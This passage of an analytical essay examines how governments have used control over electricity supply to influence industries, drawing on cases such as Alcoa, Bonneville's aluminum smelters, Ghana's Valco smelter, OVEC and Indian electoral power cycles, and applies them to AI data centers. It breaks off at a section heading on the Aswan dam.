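Alcoa once used electricity to keep competitors out. Making a pound of aluminum took roughly ten kilowatt-hours, and in 1894 the company, then under an earlier name, got the new power company at Niagara Falls to promise not to supply any other smelter.

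In the 1940s federal officials used loans, government-owned plants and public power to create competitors to Alcoa. Reynolds Metals, a foil maker, borrowed from a federal lender to build smelters in Alabama and at Longview, Washington. The Longview plant cost $6.5 million and opened in September 1941, according to Judge Knox's 1950 ruling in the antitrust case *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*. The government also built its own smelters for the war, including three in Oregon and Washington, and hired Alcoa to run most of them. It signed one of these contracts over the objection of Interior Secretary Harold Ickes, whose department oversaw Bonneville, according to Time's *Alcoa, Ickes & Dear Jesse*.

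By the end of the war, the government's smelters could make about 1.3 billion pounds of aluminum a year, twice as much as Alcoa's. A 1944 law required officials to dispose of them in a way that encouraged competition. Henry Kaiser's company paid $36 million for plants that had cost $90 million, including a smelter near Spokane, according to Time's *Kaiser Buys*. Reynolds took others, and the two newcomers together soon had about half of the country's smelting capacity.

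Electricity helped determine which plants were worth buying. All three government smelters in the Northwest went to Reynolds or Kaiser, while those near New York and Los Angeles, which lacked cheap hydroelectric power, did not last as aluminum producers. In 1950 Ickes reminded the president of Reynolds that the company's great opportunity had been "hydroelectric power at a reasonable rate." Perchard, in *This Thing Called GOODWILL*, quotes the letter and doubts that Reynolds would have done as well without public power. But Ickes was recalling a personal favor, and Alcoa had received Bonneville power before Reynolds did. Perchard also credits Reynolds's political connections, its federal loans and $600 million in wartime government contracts.

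Leo Harvey, a Los Angeles manufacturer, is a better test because he secured power before he had the money to use it. Time's *Move Over* reported that Bonneville assigned his company 111.5 MW from Hungry Horse Dam in Montana. The Interior Department was holding up tax breaks for Alcoa, Reynolds and Kaiser until it could bring in newcomers. Most potential newcomers withdrew because a new plant could not profitably sell aluminum for less than 22 cents a pound, and the established companies charged 18. Harvey needed a $46 million federal loan and could raise only half of the $7 million he had to contribute.

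In August 1951 the government lost patience and approved the tax breaks. That brought the total new capacity approved since the start of the Korean War to 545,000 tons, all of it for the three established companies, according to Time's *Blockade Busting*. Officials then approved Harvey's loan, but Interior Secretary Oscar Chapman blocked it. Anaconda, a large copper company, took over the plan and became the fourth American aluminum producer, according to *A boost for the Flathead* (2017). Harvey became the fifth a few years later, after signing a deal with the government for a smelter in Oregon.

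The power allocation gave another company a chance to enter the industry, but only one with capital could take it. Loans and cheap plant sales did more than public power to end Alcoa's monopoly, though public power helped the new companies survive. If a government reserved 100 MW for a small AI developer today, the developer would probably lack the capital to use it, as Harvey did, because the chips cost far more than the electricity.

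### Smelters at the back of the line

By 1951 the surplus was gone. The Columbia fell to its lowest level in 20 years, and the three companies cut their Northwest production by as much as 10 percent. The region made almost half of the country's aluminum, which the military needed for aircraft. Time's *Short Circuit* reported that Charles Wilson, who ran the defense mobilization, asked the companies to draw up plans to move some of their equipment to places with more power. He also asked whether standby steam plants in the Northwest would be cheaper. Northwestern congressmen wanted more dams instead.

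Public utilities had the first legal claim on Bonneville's power, so the smelters could not expect to win a contest with them. In exchange for a lower price, the smelters let Bonneville interrupt part of their supply, about a quarter for a typical smelter in the early 1970s (Hanners 2020, *Power plans*). Bonneville could cut this power for up to five minutes to prevent a blackout, or for up to two hours when a power plant failed or demand peaked. The whole region got an emergency reserve without having to build power plants that would usually stand idle.

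A smelter can handle short power cuts better than long ones. Its pots have to run day and night, and if the power stays off too long, the molten bath inside them freezes solid. In April 1973, after the driest winter in decades, Bonneville began cutting interruptible power for eight hours a day. The smelter at Columbia Falls, Montana, fell to 74 percent of capacity and laid off 114 workers. It did not return to full production until February 1974, after heavy rain and snow.

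Congress strengthened the smelters' position in 1980 by giving them long-term contracts. In return, the smelters paid a premium that lowered the bills of households served by private utilities. The cost of failed nuclear plants helped push Bonneville's rates up by nearly 250 percent between 1979 and 1983. By the mid-1990s power was cheaper on the open market, and smelters threatened to leave. Bonneville cut its rates by 15 percent and gave some smelters the right to resell power they did not use.

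### Paying smelters to shut down

The right to resell power became extremely valuable in 2000, when drought and the breakdown of California's new electricity market drove up prices along the whole West Coast. The regional wholesale price reached $1,000 per megawatt-hour that December, while Bonneville's price to smelters was about $24.50, according to *The West Coast Energy Crisis* (Hanners, 2020). Even at $360 per megawatt-hour, the roughly seven kilowatt-hours that a modern smelter needed to make a pound of aluminum would have sold for about $2.50, while the aluminum was worth around 70 cents. Smelters with resale rights shut down and sold their power.

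Bonneville paid other customers to stop using their electricity. In March 2001 it bought back 420 MW from the Longview smelter for less than half the market price, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *BPA buys back 420 Mw from smelter* (2001). In June it agreed to pay other smelter operators $20 per megawatt-hour, and they had to spend part of it on wages and benefits for idle workers, according to GlobeSt's *Smelter Owner Agrees to Stay Offline* (2001). By late June industrial customers had promised to give up an average of 1,158 MW for six months starting in October. At $20 per megawatt-hour, that would cost about $100 million.

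The payments made sense for Bonneville because buying the same power on the market would have cost much more. It had feared a rate increase of about 250 percent. But the agency had created much of the problem itself by agreeing to supply about 1,500 MW to the smelters and a few other industrial customers, partly at the energy secretary's request. It had no legal duty to serve the smelters after September 2001. GAO's *Bonneville Power Administration* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, puts the cost of all buy-backs, including those from private utilities, at about $450 million in fiscal year 2002 and $370 million in 2003.

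By the summer of 2001 all ten smelters in the region had closed or were barely running, and the industry never recovered. It was already declining because foreign smelters had cheaper power and labor, and the crisis sped up that decline.

The smelters were easy to interrupt when their contracts allowed it, but expensive to interrupt when they held firm rights to power. A data center with a firm contract would also be expensive to interrupt, and if it could resell its power, it might even profit from closing. Governments therefore have to settle the terms for a shortage before they connect a customer.

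### Orders from wartime governments

Japan's government avoided this problem by taking control of the power supply itself. A 1938 law required private companies to hand over their main transmission lines and many power plants to a new state-directed company in exchange for shares. The company began work in April 1939. Within months, drought and a lack of coal caused a serious power shortage, and the government began rationing electricity, giving priority to war industries. In 1942 it also merged the local distributors into nine regional companies.

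Officials could now decide which factories ran, without having to negotiate contracts with them. But they could not allocate power that plants lacked the coal or water to generate. The system lasted until 1951, when nine private regional utilities replaced it under the American occupation.

The United States left its private utilities in private hands during World War II but gave them orders. In March 1943 the War Production Board told the federal Bonneville Power Administration to make 75 to 150 MW available for a "mystery load" in southeastern Washington, Kramer reports. The load was Hanford, which made plutonium for atomic bombs. The government also controlled scarce metals, so many farm cooperatives had to wait for wire to build their lines.

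The Defense Production Act of 1950 carries on these wartime powers, though most of them expire unless Congress renews them. It lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities and require companies to fill defense orders before others. In January 2001, the government used it to make gas suppliers keep serving a California utility that they feared could not pay. A similar order could move one data center's transformers or gas turbines ahead of a competitor's in a manufacturer's queue. The president would have to connect the order to national defense, which the act defines broadly.

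A president can also use the act to impose requirements on AI developers directly, rather than through their power supply. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used it to require companies training the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

A different law, the Federal Power Act, lets the energy secretary order emergency changes in how the grid runs. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department used it to let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers. Because such orders are temporary, they can help in a short emergency but are poorly suited to choosing which companies grow.

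### How governments ration power to data centers

Governments short of power have begun to write rules specifically for data centers. The Chinese provinces in the table have plenty of power, but they use its price to influence what data centers buy.

| Place | Rule | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | A 2025 law requires new large customers to cut their use or run backup generators before the grid operator blacks out other customers | 75 MW, which regulators can lower; the duty covers connections made after 2025 | Connection requests passed 200 GW in late 2025; the governor paused new approvals in August 2026 |
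| Singapore | A pause on new data centers from 2019 to 2022, then a competition based on energy efficiency and economic value | About 60 MW on offer in the first round | Four winners from more than 20 proposals, with about 80 MW between them |
| Ireland | Since 2021, grid companies have weighed a site's location, flexibility and own generation; a December 2025 policy requires new sites to provide generation or storage to match their demand | The main duties apply from about 10 MW | Very few new connections around Dublin; data centers still reached 22 percent of national electricity use in 2024 |
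| Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, China | Local subsidies cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips | Large data centers; press reports gave no exact size | Sites using Nvidia chips do not qualify; the effect on chip purchases is unclear |

The Texas law requires much the same service that Bonneville bought from its smelters, but as a condition of connecting rather than in exchange for a lower price. It applies equally to AI developers and bitcoin miners. Applicants must also pay at least $100,000 for a grid study and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state. Connection requests kept rising anyway, which is unsurprising because $100,000 is a tiny part of the cost of a large campus.

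Singapore has had the most direct say over which companies grow. In 2023 it chose Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese company GDS, and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance to expand their data centers there. Applicants had to keep their total electricity use to no more than 1.3 times what their computers used, which effectively required efficient cooling. Publishing the criteria makes it easier for losing companies to spot favoritism, although one criterion, "economic value", leaves officials a lot of discretion. A second round, which opened in December 2025, offered at least 200 MW and set stricter standards for efficiency and clean power.

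These amounts are small for frontier AI. The four winners' 80 MW is less than half of what OpenAI's site at Abilene was already using in December 2025. Singapore can choose which companies serve its local market, but a company it turns down can build a much larger site across the border in Malaysia.

Ireland's policy affects newcomers more than the companies already there. A data center that secured a connection before 2021 could usually keep expanding up to its contracted limit, while new applicants near Dublin waited. The shortage therefore protected established operators from competition, which was probably not the regulator's aim. The 2025 policy lets newcomers connect if they can afford to provide their own generation or storage. After a transition period of several years, they must also match 80 percent of their annual electricity use with new Irish renewable power.

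Of the four rules, only the Chinese subsidies deal with AI chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments had increased them after technology companies complained about the cost of running Chinese chips, which used roughly 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. If the subsidy halves the price of power, a data center that switches to Chinese chips would still pay 25 to 35 percent less for electricity than before.

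That saving is small compared with the cost of the chips, so it is unlikely to persuade a developer that can freely buy better ones. Chinese developers did not have that choice, because the United States restricted exports of the best chips and Beijing discouraged purchases of the weaker versions that remained legal. The central government had also told data centers with state funding to use domestic chips. The subsidies made compliance cheaper but were probably not the main reason for it.

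### What an interruption costs an AI developer

Some energy specialists want to give data centers faster connections if they agree to use less power when supply is short. *Power Access for AI*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this a "flexibility compact" and argues that grid planners should count such promises only if they can verify them. Its author, Arushi Sharma Frank, advises Emerald AI, which sells software for this purpose.

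Data centers can stop more easily than smelters because a training run can save its progress and resume later, and no metal hardens inside the equipment. The main cost is idle chips. Suppose a 1 GW campus has $35 billion of chips that last five years. Each hour of complete shutdown would waste about $800,000 worth of chip time, so 100 hours a year would cost $80 million annually, or $400 million over five years. A one-year delay in opening the campus would cost about $5.4 billion, based on scaling up the Carnegie study's estimate for a 100 MW site.

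On those figures, a developer should accept 100 hours of interruption to open a year earlier. Batteries or backup generators could reduce the cost of those interruptions. A government that asks only for flexibility in return for an early connection is therefore using less than a tenth of its leverage.

Interrupting power is also a poor way to influence how developers build or use AI. A grid operator that orders a campus to cut its power by 20 percent sees only the campus's total power use. The company can pause its least urgent work and keep running the model that most worries officials, or move that model to another site. Cutting all the power would stop everything at the campus. To stop only one model, a government would need to know which machines were running it, and electricity meters don't record that.

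Interrupting some developers before others could also count as undue discrimination, one of the objections that FERC raised to PJM's plan.

### Which companies and what equipment

A shortage of electricity gives governments influence over which companies grow, but mainly over those that still need a connection. Singapore used this influence deliberately, while Ireland's rules incidentally protected companies that already had contracts. At Bonneville, power allocation helped Alcoa's new rivals only when they also had money. Microsoft or Google can usually build in another country if one government turns them down, so these decisions are likely to matter more to smaller companies that depend on a single site.

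The evidence on equipment is weaker. Governments short of power have asked for efficient cooling, backup generators, batteries and controls that can reduce demand quickly, all of which ease the shortage. The type of AI chip matters much less to the grid, and the one clear attempt to use electricity to influence the choice of chip came from Chinese provinces with power to spare.

The prediction that scarce electricity gives governments more influence over AI would be doubtful if governments with ample electricity regularly won as much say over operators and their equipment. China already looks like a counterexample on chips, though its central government had other ways to make companies comply. The case for the prediction would be much stronger if Singapore or Ireland began requiring particular chips or security measures in exchange for scarce power, and large developers accepted.

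## Long supply contracts and the shift of bargaining power

Bonneville had to pay the smelters it supplied to stay closed in 2001 because it had promised them firm power before the shortage began. Contracts for firm power usually last ten to thirty years, and bargaining power can shift considerably in that time. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" for one such shift, arguing that power tends to move from a foreign investor to the host government once the investor has built something it cannot move out of the country.

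The theory fits aluminum smelters fairly well. Data centers are exposed in the same way, but their most expensive equipment wears out so quickly that the developer soon gets another chance to leave. The utility that built a power plant for them may then have less bargaining power than the developer.

### How a bargain obsolesces

Suppose a smelter costs $100 million to build and will earn $150 million over its life, after running costs, for a profit of $50 million. A similar smelter abroad would make a profit of $40 million. Before construction, the host government can demand at most $10 million, because the investor would build abroad if asked for more. After construction, the investor has already spent the $100 million. If it could recover only $20 million by selling the equipment, the government could demand up to $130 million before the investor would do better to sell and leave.

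An investor that expects to lose bargaining power will want a long fixed-price contract, a guarantee from its own government, or a plant it can build in stages, and Kaiser Aluminum got all three in Ghana.

### Why Ghana's dam needed a smelter

Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first leader after independence in 1957, wanted to dam the Volta River to industrialize the country. Engineers from another Kaiser company reviewed the plan in 1959 and recommended a site at Akosombo. They confirmed that only a large industrial customer could justify the dam, according to the World Bank's *Operations Evaluation Report* (1972). They expected general customers in southern Ghana to need 121 MW in 1970, but the dam's first four generators could supply 588 MW.

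The customer was the Volta Aluminium Company (Valco), which Kaiser and Reynolds owned. The World Bank thought Valco should pay at least $3 per megawatt-hour and preferably $3.50. Ghana suggested about $3.25, and Valco offered $2.50. Kaiser considered withdrawing, and the two sides settled on $2.625, or about $29 in today's money. Judging by Valco's payments in 1970, the difference between that price and $3.50 cost Ghana about $1.8 million a year.

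The World Bank persuaded the parties to fix the price for 30 years instead of 50, though Valco could renew for another 20 at a price set by a formula. Valco also got a ten-year tax holiday. In return, it promised to pay in dollars for a minimum amount of power each year, whether or not it used the power. This "take-or-pay" promise gave Ghana foreign currency to help repay the dam's lenders. The loans and the smelter agreements depended on one another, and the parties signed them in February 1962.

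The US government lent $96 million for the smelter and insured the owners' $32 million against political risks. Ghana also needed the World Bank's consent to change Valco's electricity price. A later Ghanaian government that wanted more money would have to deal with the US government and the World Bank as well as Kaiser.

Ghana paid for about half of the power project and spent its money first. According to Decker (2011), in *Corporate Political Activity in Less Developed Countries*, the dam was essentially complete by mid-1965, and construction of the smelter began that year. For about three years, Ghana was committed to a dam that needed a smelter Kaiser had not yet built. The contract also obliged Ghana to supply more power as the smelter grew, so Ghana could not ask for better terms each time Valco expanded.

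### How Ghana reopened the deal

By 1980 the smelter was using 70 percent of Ghana's electricity and making a fifth of Kaiser's aluminum, according to Multinational Monitor (1980). Neither side could easily do without the other. Small increases had brought the smelter's electricity price to about $5 per megawatt-hour by the early 1980s, but after inflation that was worth little more than half of the original $2.625.

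Jerry Rawlings, a critic of multinational companies, seized power at the end of 1981. The following year, Valco's workers urged the government to renegotiate such contracts and consider nationalization, Multinational Monitor (1982) reported. In January 1983 the government announced it would seek a revision, according to Ronald Graham. A severe drought then lowered the lake behind the dam, and Ghana cut power to the smelter until the smelter stopped operating.

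The two sides signed new terms on July 10, 1984, Talking Drums (1984) reported, and these took effect in 1985. The price rose to about $17, roughly 80 percent more than in the original deal after adjusting for inflation. The drought probably helped Ghana, which had little to lose by refusing to supply the smelter when there was no water to run the generators. But Talking Drums' *The Colour And Numbers Role* (1984) pointed out that the smelter could not restart without rain, even with a new contract.

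Decker doubts that Vernon's theory explains Kaiser's experience. The company's influence in Ghana declined after 1963, before it had sunk any money in the smelter, and Decker argues that its terms never obsolesced. In this account, Kaiser was powerful because it could carry messages between two governments that distrusted each other. This explains the Nkrumah years well, but the 1985 price increase looks much more like what Vernon described. It came 23 years after the original agreement, following a coup and a drought, so the shift was neither quick nor automatic.

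The original 30-year term ended in April 1997. Valco claimed its right to renew, but the government argued that the renewal was invalid without parliament's approval. According to GhanaWeb's *Position of Ghana on the Arrangements with Valco* (2008), Ghana said in 2003 that Valco paid $11 per megawatt-hour for power that cost $65 to produce, and it asked Valco to pay $30. ModernGhana gives Valco's price around 2000 as $15, and a surcharge that Valco had stopped paying may explain the difference. The $65 was an average that included expensive fuel-burning plants. Power from the dam, which the original deal had promised Valco, cost $25, so Ghana was asking for only slightly more than that power cost to produce.

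Valco shut down completely on April 30, 2003, because of power shortages. Kaiser, by then bankrupt, expected to sell its 90 percent share to Ghana for between $35 million and $100 million, according to GhanaWeb's *Govt To Buy VALCO* (2003). Ghana paid $18.5 million in October 2004, according to the U.S. Embassy in Accra's *Kaiser Completes Sale of Valco to the Government of Ghana* (2004). The government had won the negotiation, but it could not afford to run the smelter at full capacity, and the plant has been idle or partly closed for much of the time since.

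### Mozambique and South32 both lose

The Mozal smelter in Mozambique closed before its owner and the government could agree on a price for electricity. The $2 billion plant was the country's largest industrial facility and needs about 950 MW. It bought power through Eskom, South Africa's state utility, under a contract that ended in March 2026. South32, the Australian company that owns 63.7 percent of Mozal, could not secure a new long-term supply and put the plant on care and maintenance that month, according to McKay (2026), in *South32 waiting for IDC to play hand in Mozal sale*.

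The shutdown cost South32 $117 million, according to allAfrica's *South32 Recorded Costs of 117 Million Dollars As Result of Mozal Shutdown* (2026). At full output, a price increase of $14 per megawatt-hour would have cost the smelter about the same amount every year. An owner will pay a very high price for power to keep a sunk investment running, but not one that means losing money on every ton of aluminum. Mozambique may be able to sell the power elsewhere, but it has lost the smelter's jobs and exports.

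South32 also owns the Hillside smelter in South Africa, whose contract with Eskom runs until 2031. Alcoa agreed to buy Hillside and other South32 aluminum assets for up to $5.6 billion (Stoddard, 2026, *South32's $5.6bn aluminium sale to Alcoa includes Hillside*). Shareholders approved the sale, which excluded Mozal, in October 2026 (Diarra, 2026, *South32 Alcoa Sale Skips Mozambique Smelter*). Alcoa was willing to buy a smelter with five years of agreed power, but Mozal, which had no power contract, was still for sale.

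### When the government was the customer

In the early 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) expanded its plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Paducah, Kentucky, and built a third near Portsmouth, Ohio, to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Enrichment took so much electricity that by 1957 the commission was using 6.7 percent of the country's supply, according to Richard Rhodes's *Dark Sun*, as quoted in the reading notes *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*. American data centers of all kinds used about 4.4 percent of it in 2023.

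Fifteen private utilities formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) in October 1952 to supply power to the Portsmouth gaseous diffusion plant. Two weeks later, OVEC signed a 25-year contract for 1,800 MW, then the country's largest sale of power to a single customer, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Role of the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Cold War History* (2017). OVEC built two coal plants, with a combined capacity of about 2,350 MW, and 776 circuit miles of high-voltage line for about $385 million.

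In this case, the private company was investing in a plant to supply a government that might cancel. The contract addressed that risk with cancellation charges (Law Insider, 1952), though the available text includes amendments up to 1993, so some of its terms may be later additions. If the government canceled in the first year of full operation, it owed 28 months of fixed charges on top of its payments during the notice period. The penalty fell to 15 months in the seventh year and to nothing from the eleventh. The coal plants also had other possible customers, because the utilities behind OVEC could take power that the government did not need.

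The government's promise to pay let OVEC borrow nearly all the money. Its owners expected to put in no more than $20 million, about 5 percent of the total. The government also promised to help OVEC get priority for scarce materials. Both coal plants began operating in 1955, and the contract called for the last of their 11 generators by June 1956, less than four years after signing. The utilities agreed to supply up to 465 MW from their existing systems in the meantime, so enrichment did not have to wait for the new plants.

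The government did not press OVEC for better terms once the plants were running. It needed the uranium, the contract tied its payments to OVEC's costs, and it would have needed the same utilities for any later expansion. The government kept its side of the contract. It gave notice in September 2000, and the contract ended in April 2003, according to the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation. The plants far outlasted the government's need for them, and the utilities have since committed to buying their output until 2040. When the aging plants lost money, a 2019 Ohio law made the state's electricity customers cover part of the losses, which cost them hundreds of millions of dollars before lawmakers ended the charge in 2025.

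### What a day without power costs an AI developer

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a 1 GW AI data center at $50–60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's equipment. Companies commonly write such equipment off over five or six years. At the five-year rate used earlier for interruptions, these chips lose about $19 million of value a day, whether or not they have power. (At $30 billion, they would lose about $16 million.)

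Electricity costs far less than leaving new chips idle. At $60 per megawatt-hour, supplying 1 GW for a day costs about $1.4 million. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think Microsoft will pay at least $110 per megawatt-hour for nuclear power from Three Mile Island, and at $110 the daily cost is still only $2.6 million. A developer should therefore be willing to pay several times the normal price for electricity rather than let new chips sit idle.

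OpenAI's reported contract with Oracle gives a rough idea of how high the electricity price could go. At $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 GW, Oracle would receive around $1,500 for every megawatt-hour of computing at full use. Electricity would have to cost about 25 times the $60 in the earlier example before closing would save Oracle money. The Mozal smelter closed over a far smaller increase. In principle, a government could take much more from a running data center than from a smelter.

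A developer threatened with a power cutoff can truck its chips to another building, if one has power ready. Moving a row of smelting pots was never practical. If finding a building took a year, the chips would lose about $7 billion in value in the meantime. In the last six months of their useful life, they have at most $3.5 billion left to lose, so the threat weakens every month after the chips arrive.

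### Each generation of chips reopens the bargain

A data center's chips need replacing after about five years, and the developer then has to decide where to put the next $35 billion. The Akosombo dam has been generating power for more than 60 years. Over the same period, a data center would need about 12 generations of chips, and the developer could install any of them elsewhere. A government that had treated the developer badly would presumably lose the investment at the next replacement.

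Even then, the developer is not entirely free to leave. On Huang's figures, $15–25 billion of the original investment went into things other than Nvidia's equipment, such as the building, cooling and electrical gear, and much of that lasts for decades and cannot be moved. Developers can also replace chips in batches, and a campus that replaces a fifth of them each year always has roughly half of their total value at stake. The pressure to stay is therefore steadier than the five-year cycle suggests, though much weaker than for a dam or smelter.

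In 1987 the political scientist Stephen Kobrin found that, unlike in mining and oil, host governments generally did not gain bargaining power over foreign manufacturers after the companies had invested. A host government has less power over a company that keeps bringing in new technology, because the government wants the next version too. Frontier AI is an extreme case, since a site that misses one generation of chips is no longer at the frontier.

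So far, governments have been tougher on new data centers than on existing ones, the opposite of what Vernon's argument implies. The Texas pause spared data centers already running, and Ireland's restrictions fell mainly on newcomers. The law explains much of this, since a regulator can refuse a new connection without breaking any promise, while an existing customer has a contract and a right to fair rates. Reputation also matters, because dozens of developers are watching how Texas treats the others, whereas Ghana had only one smelter to bargain with.

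Taxes are a more likely way for American states to reopen old bargains. Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. If a state with a 6 percent tax ended its exemption, replacing $35 billion of chips would cost the owner an extra $2.1 billion, about as much as four years of electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. The owner could avoid the tax by installing the new chips in another state, but would leave an expensive building behind.

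### Who is left with the power plant

Technology companies have recently signed power contracts that last through several generations of chips.

| Buyer and power source | Size | Length | Who loses if AI demand falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | 20 years | Microsoft, then the plant's owner, Constellation |
| Meta: Clinton nuclear plant, Illinois | 1,121 MW | 20 years from 2027 | Meta, then Constellation |
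| Amazon: Susquehanna nuclear plant, Pennsylvania | Up to 1,920 MW | Until 2042 | Amazon, then the plant's main owner, Talen |
| Google: restart of Duane Arnold nuclear plant, Iowa | Most of 615 MW | 25 years | Google, then the plant's owner, NextEra |
| Meta: three new gas plants, Louisiana | 2,262 MW | 15 years | Meta, then customers of the utility, Entergy |

If AI demand falls during one of the nuclear contracts, the technology company still has to pay for the power or resell it, perhaps at a loss. After the contract ends, the plant owner's shareholders bear most of the risk, because none of these plants belongs to a utility that can add the loss to its customers' bills. Taxpayers also bear some risk, because the Energy Department lent $1 billion in November 2025 for the restart at Three Mile Island and could lose money if the borrower fails.

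Louisiana's gas plants are more like OVEC's coal plants. State regulators approved them in August 2025 to serve Meta's Hyperion campus, at a cost of about $3.2 billion. Gas plants usually run for 30 years or more. If Entergy writes these off evenly over 30 years and Meta leaves after 15, about $1.6 billion of the cost will remain, or about $1,450 for each of Entergy's 1.1 million customers in the state, before any return to investors. Other customers may well need the power by then, particularly if Entergy has closed older plants, so they would be paying for plants they use.

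Meta's own commitment to the Hyperion buildings is much shorter. Under an October 2025 financing deal with the investment firm Blue Owl, it leases them for an initial four years, with options to extend, and guarantees part of their value if it leaves. Still, the initial lease lasts about as long as one generation of chips, while the gas plants will probably outlast five or six generations.

An exit fee equal to the unpaid balance would protect Entergy's other customers, and Meta could afford it. The full $3.2 billion for the Louisiana plants is less than the value the chips in a 1 GW campus lose in six months. A shorter commitment is reasonable where the plant would be useful to other customers anyway.

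Long contracts also limit what a government can ask for later. None of the five deals is known to include conditions on how the buyer trains or secures its AI models. A government that wanted to add them would have to break a contract, change the law or wait for the developer to need something else. Developers need more power so often that the wait may be short. The best time to ask is probably when a company applies to expand a large campus, because it has already invested a lot there and the government has not yet promised the extra supply. Ghana gave up that opportunity in 1962 when it agreed in advance to supply power for the smelter's growth.

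Governments should therefore get more from developers that want to expand than from those content with the electricity they have. If several governments imposed costly new terms mid-contract on data centers already in operation, and developers kept installing new chips in them, Vernon's original theory would fit AI better than this version.

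## Electricity and data centers in electoral and foreign politics

A government's demands in return for electricity depend on what its leaders want. Past leaders have used electricity to win elections, to make a regime look legitimate while excluding some people from its benefits, and to reward or punish other countries. If today's politicians are similar, they will use their control over data centers' electricity mainly to deliver low bills, jobs and visible victories, and rarely to govern how AI models behave. The record so far mostly fits that prediction, though deals between governments are a partial exception.

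### Extra power before Indian elections

State governments in India own most of the companies that distribute electricity, and they appoint the top managers. Many states have had too little power to meet demand, so managers decide every day which areas to cut off. A government facing an election can press them to keep power on in the areas where it needs votes.

Baskaran, Min and Uppal (2015), in *Election cycles and electricity provision*, used satellite images taken at night to look for increases in electricity supply around special elections that states held after a legislator died. Because the timing of these deaths is unrelated to the power supply, the election is the likely cause if the constituency suddenly gets brighter.

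In data on about 4,000 constituencies, places with a special election got brighter that year. The effect was larger where the previous race had been close, where the seat had belonged to the ruling party or its allies, and where the state government had only a small majority. The International Growth Centre's *Political distortions in the Indian electricity sector* gives the example of Atrauli in Uttar Pradesh, where 26 percent of villages had lights visible from space in 2003, 72 percent in the election year of 2004, and 24 percent the year after. Atrauli is not part of the main comparison because its former legislator was alive. The extra power seems to have come from constituencies that had no election, and the wider district's economy did not grow faster.

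Min and Golden (2014), in *Electoral cycles in electricity losses in India*, studied power that the state company in Uttar Pradesh sent out but never billed. It amounted to 29 percent of supply between 1970 and 2010, according to *The shocking link between politics and electricity in India* (2014), and rose by about three percentage points just before elections. Unbilled power can rise without meter tampering because rural customers usually pay a flat fee. If the company supplies a village for 18 hours a day instead of 12, farmers can run their irrigation pumps 50 percent longer while the company's revenue stays the same.

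*Theft and Loss of Electricity in an Indian State* (Golden and Min 2012), an earlier version of the research, gives more detail on 2000 to 2009. Losses averaged 34.1 percent in election years and 31.4 percent in other years. That comparison rests on only two elections in a decade when losses were falling anyway, and losses in 2007 were less than one percentage point higher than the year before. The longer record in the 2014 paper is more convincing evidence of an election cycle.

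The evidence that unbilled power wins votes is weaker. In 2007, sitting legislators had roughly a third better odds of re-election where the loss rate was ten percentage points higher, but the estimate was only marginally significant, and Golden and Min found no such effect in 2002. Losses were highest where irrigation pumps used a large share of the power. Only fairly prosperous farmers could afford a pump, so much of the benefit probably went to them rather than the poorest voters.

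Politicians can also help their voters by manipulating electricity bills. Mahadevan (2024) compared billing records in West Bengal with satellite images to study how ruling parties gave their own constituencies a hidden subsidy in this way.

American governors have no such control over the power supply, but the Indian studies suggest that when electricity is short and officials can choose who gets it, they will favor the thousands of voters who live around a data center over the data center itself.

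### India's drive to connect every household

In September 2017 Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched a program to connect every willing household in India, with a budget of about $2.5 billion. Poor households paid nothing. By March 2019, weeks before a national election, the government had reported about 26 million new connections and nearly universal coverage. A connection is easy to count and announce, but it does not guarantee many hours of power. In 2018 the government had declared that every village had electricity, under a rule that counted a village as electrified once a tenth of its households had a connection.

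An older Indian program allows a better test of what connections do for people. It began in 2005 and connected 17.5 million households by 2011, about one in five rural households, according to the University of Maryland. At first it covered only villages with settlements of at least 300 people. *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?* (Burlig and Preonas, 2024) therefore compares villages just above that limit with similar ones just below it, and also follows villages that got power earlier and later.

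The program gave people more electricity, but after three to five years it had brought them little economic benefit. Burlig and Preonas estimate that fully electrifying a small village costs more than it is worth, while fully electrifying a large one earns a 33 percent return. Small villages may lack the customers, roads or credit that businesses need to benefit from power. Preonas told the University of Maryland that villagers may still gain in comfort and convenience, which the study did not try to measure.

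A politician can therefore win credit for a project whose economic benefits are small or arrive much later. Data centers offer governors a similar opportunity, because a company can announce a $10 billion investment when it picks a site, long before anyone can check how many permanent jobs the data center created.

### Lenin's slogan and South Africa's townships

In 1920 Lenin declared that communism was Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country. The slogan associated the new regime with a modern life it could not yet provide, and by 1926 the electrification plan had produced only seven regional power stations.

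In South Africa, governments used electricity to separate people. The state power company, now called Eskom, supplied the mines, railways, factories and white towns. Most Black households had no electricity, even in townships close to power stations. By the late 1980s Eskom had so much spare generating capacity that it was mothballing some stations, so a shortage of power did not explain this. Apartheid law had long treated Black city residents as temporary, and township councils had too few businesses to tax and could not pay for wires. From the mid-1980s, residents of Soweto and other townships refused to pay rent and service charges, partly to protest how little they got in return.

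About 36 percent of South African households had electricity when apartheid ended in 1994. The African National Congress had promised 2.5 million new connections by 2000, and Eskom and the municipalities reached that number by the end of 1999, which brought the share to about two-thirds. New customers used less than half as much power as planners had assumed, so many connections lost money. Eskom could afford its part mainly because it still had revenue from the mines and factories it had always served.

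Electrification benefited people more in South Africa than in India's small villages. The economist Taryn Dinkelman found in 2011 that it raised women's employment in rural KwaZulu-Natal by about nine percentage points, probably because electric cooking freed up time.

A government that controls electricity can exclude people for decades even when it has plenty to sell, and one that depends on those people's votes can reverse much of that exclusion in six years. The exclusion ended because the excluded majority won the right to vote, and ending it required no new means of control at Eskom.

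### How the United States lost the Aswan dam

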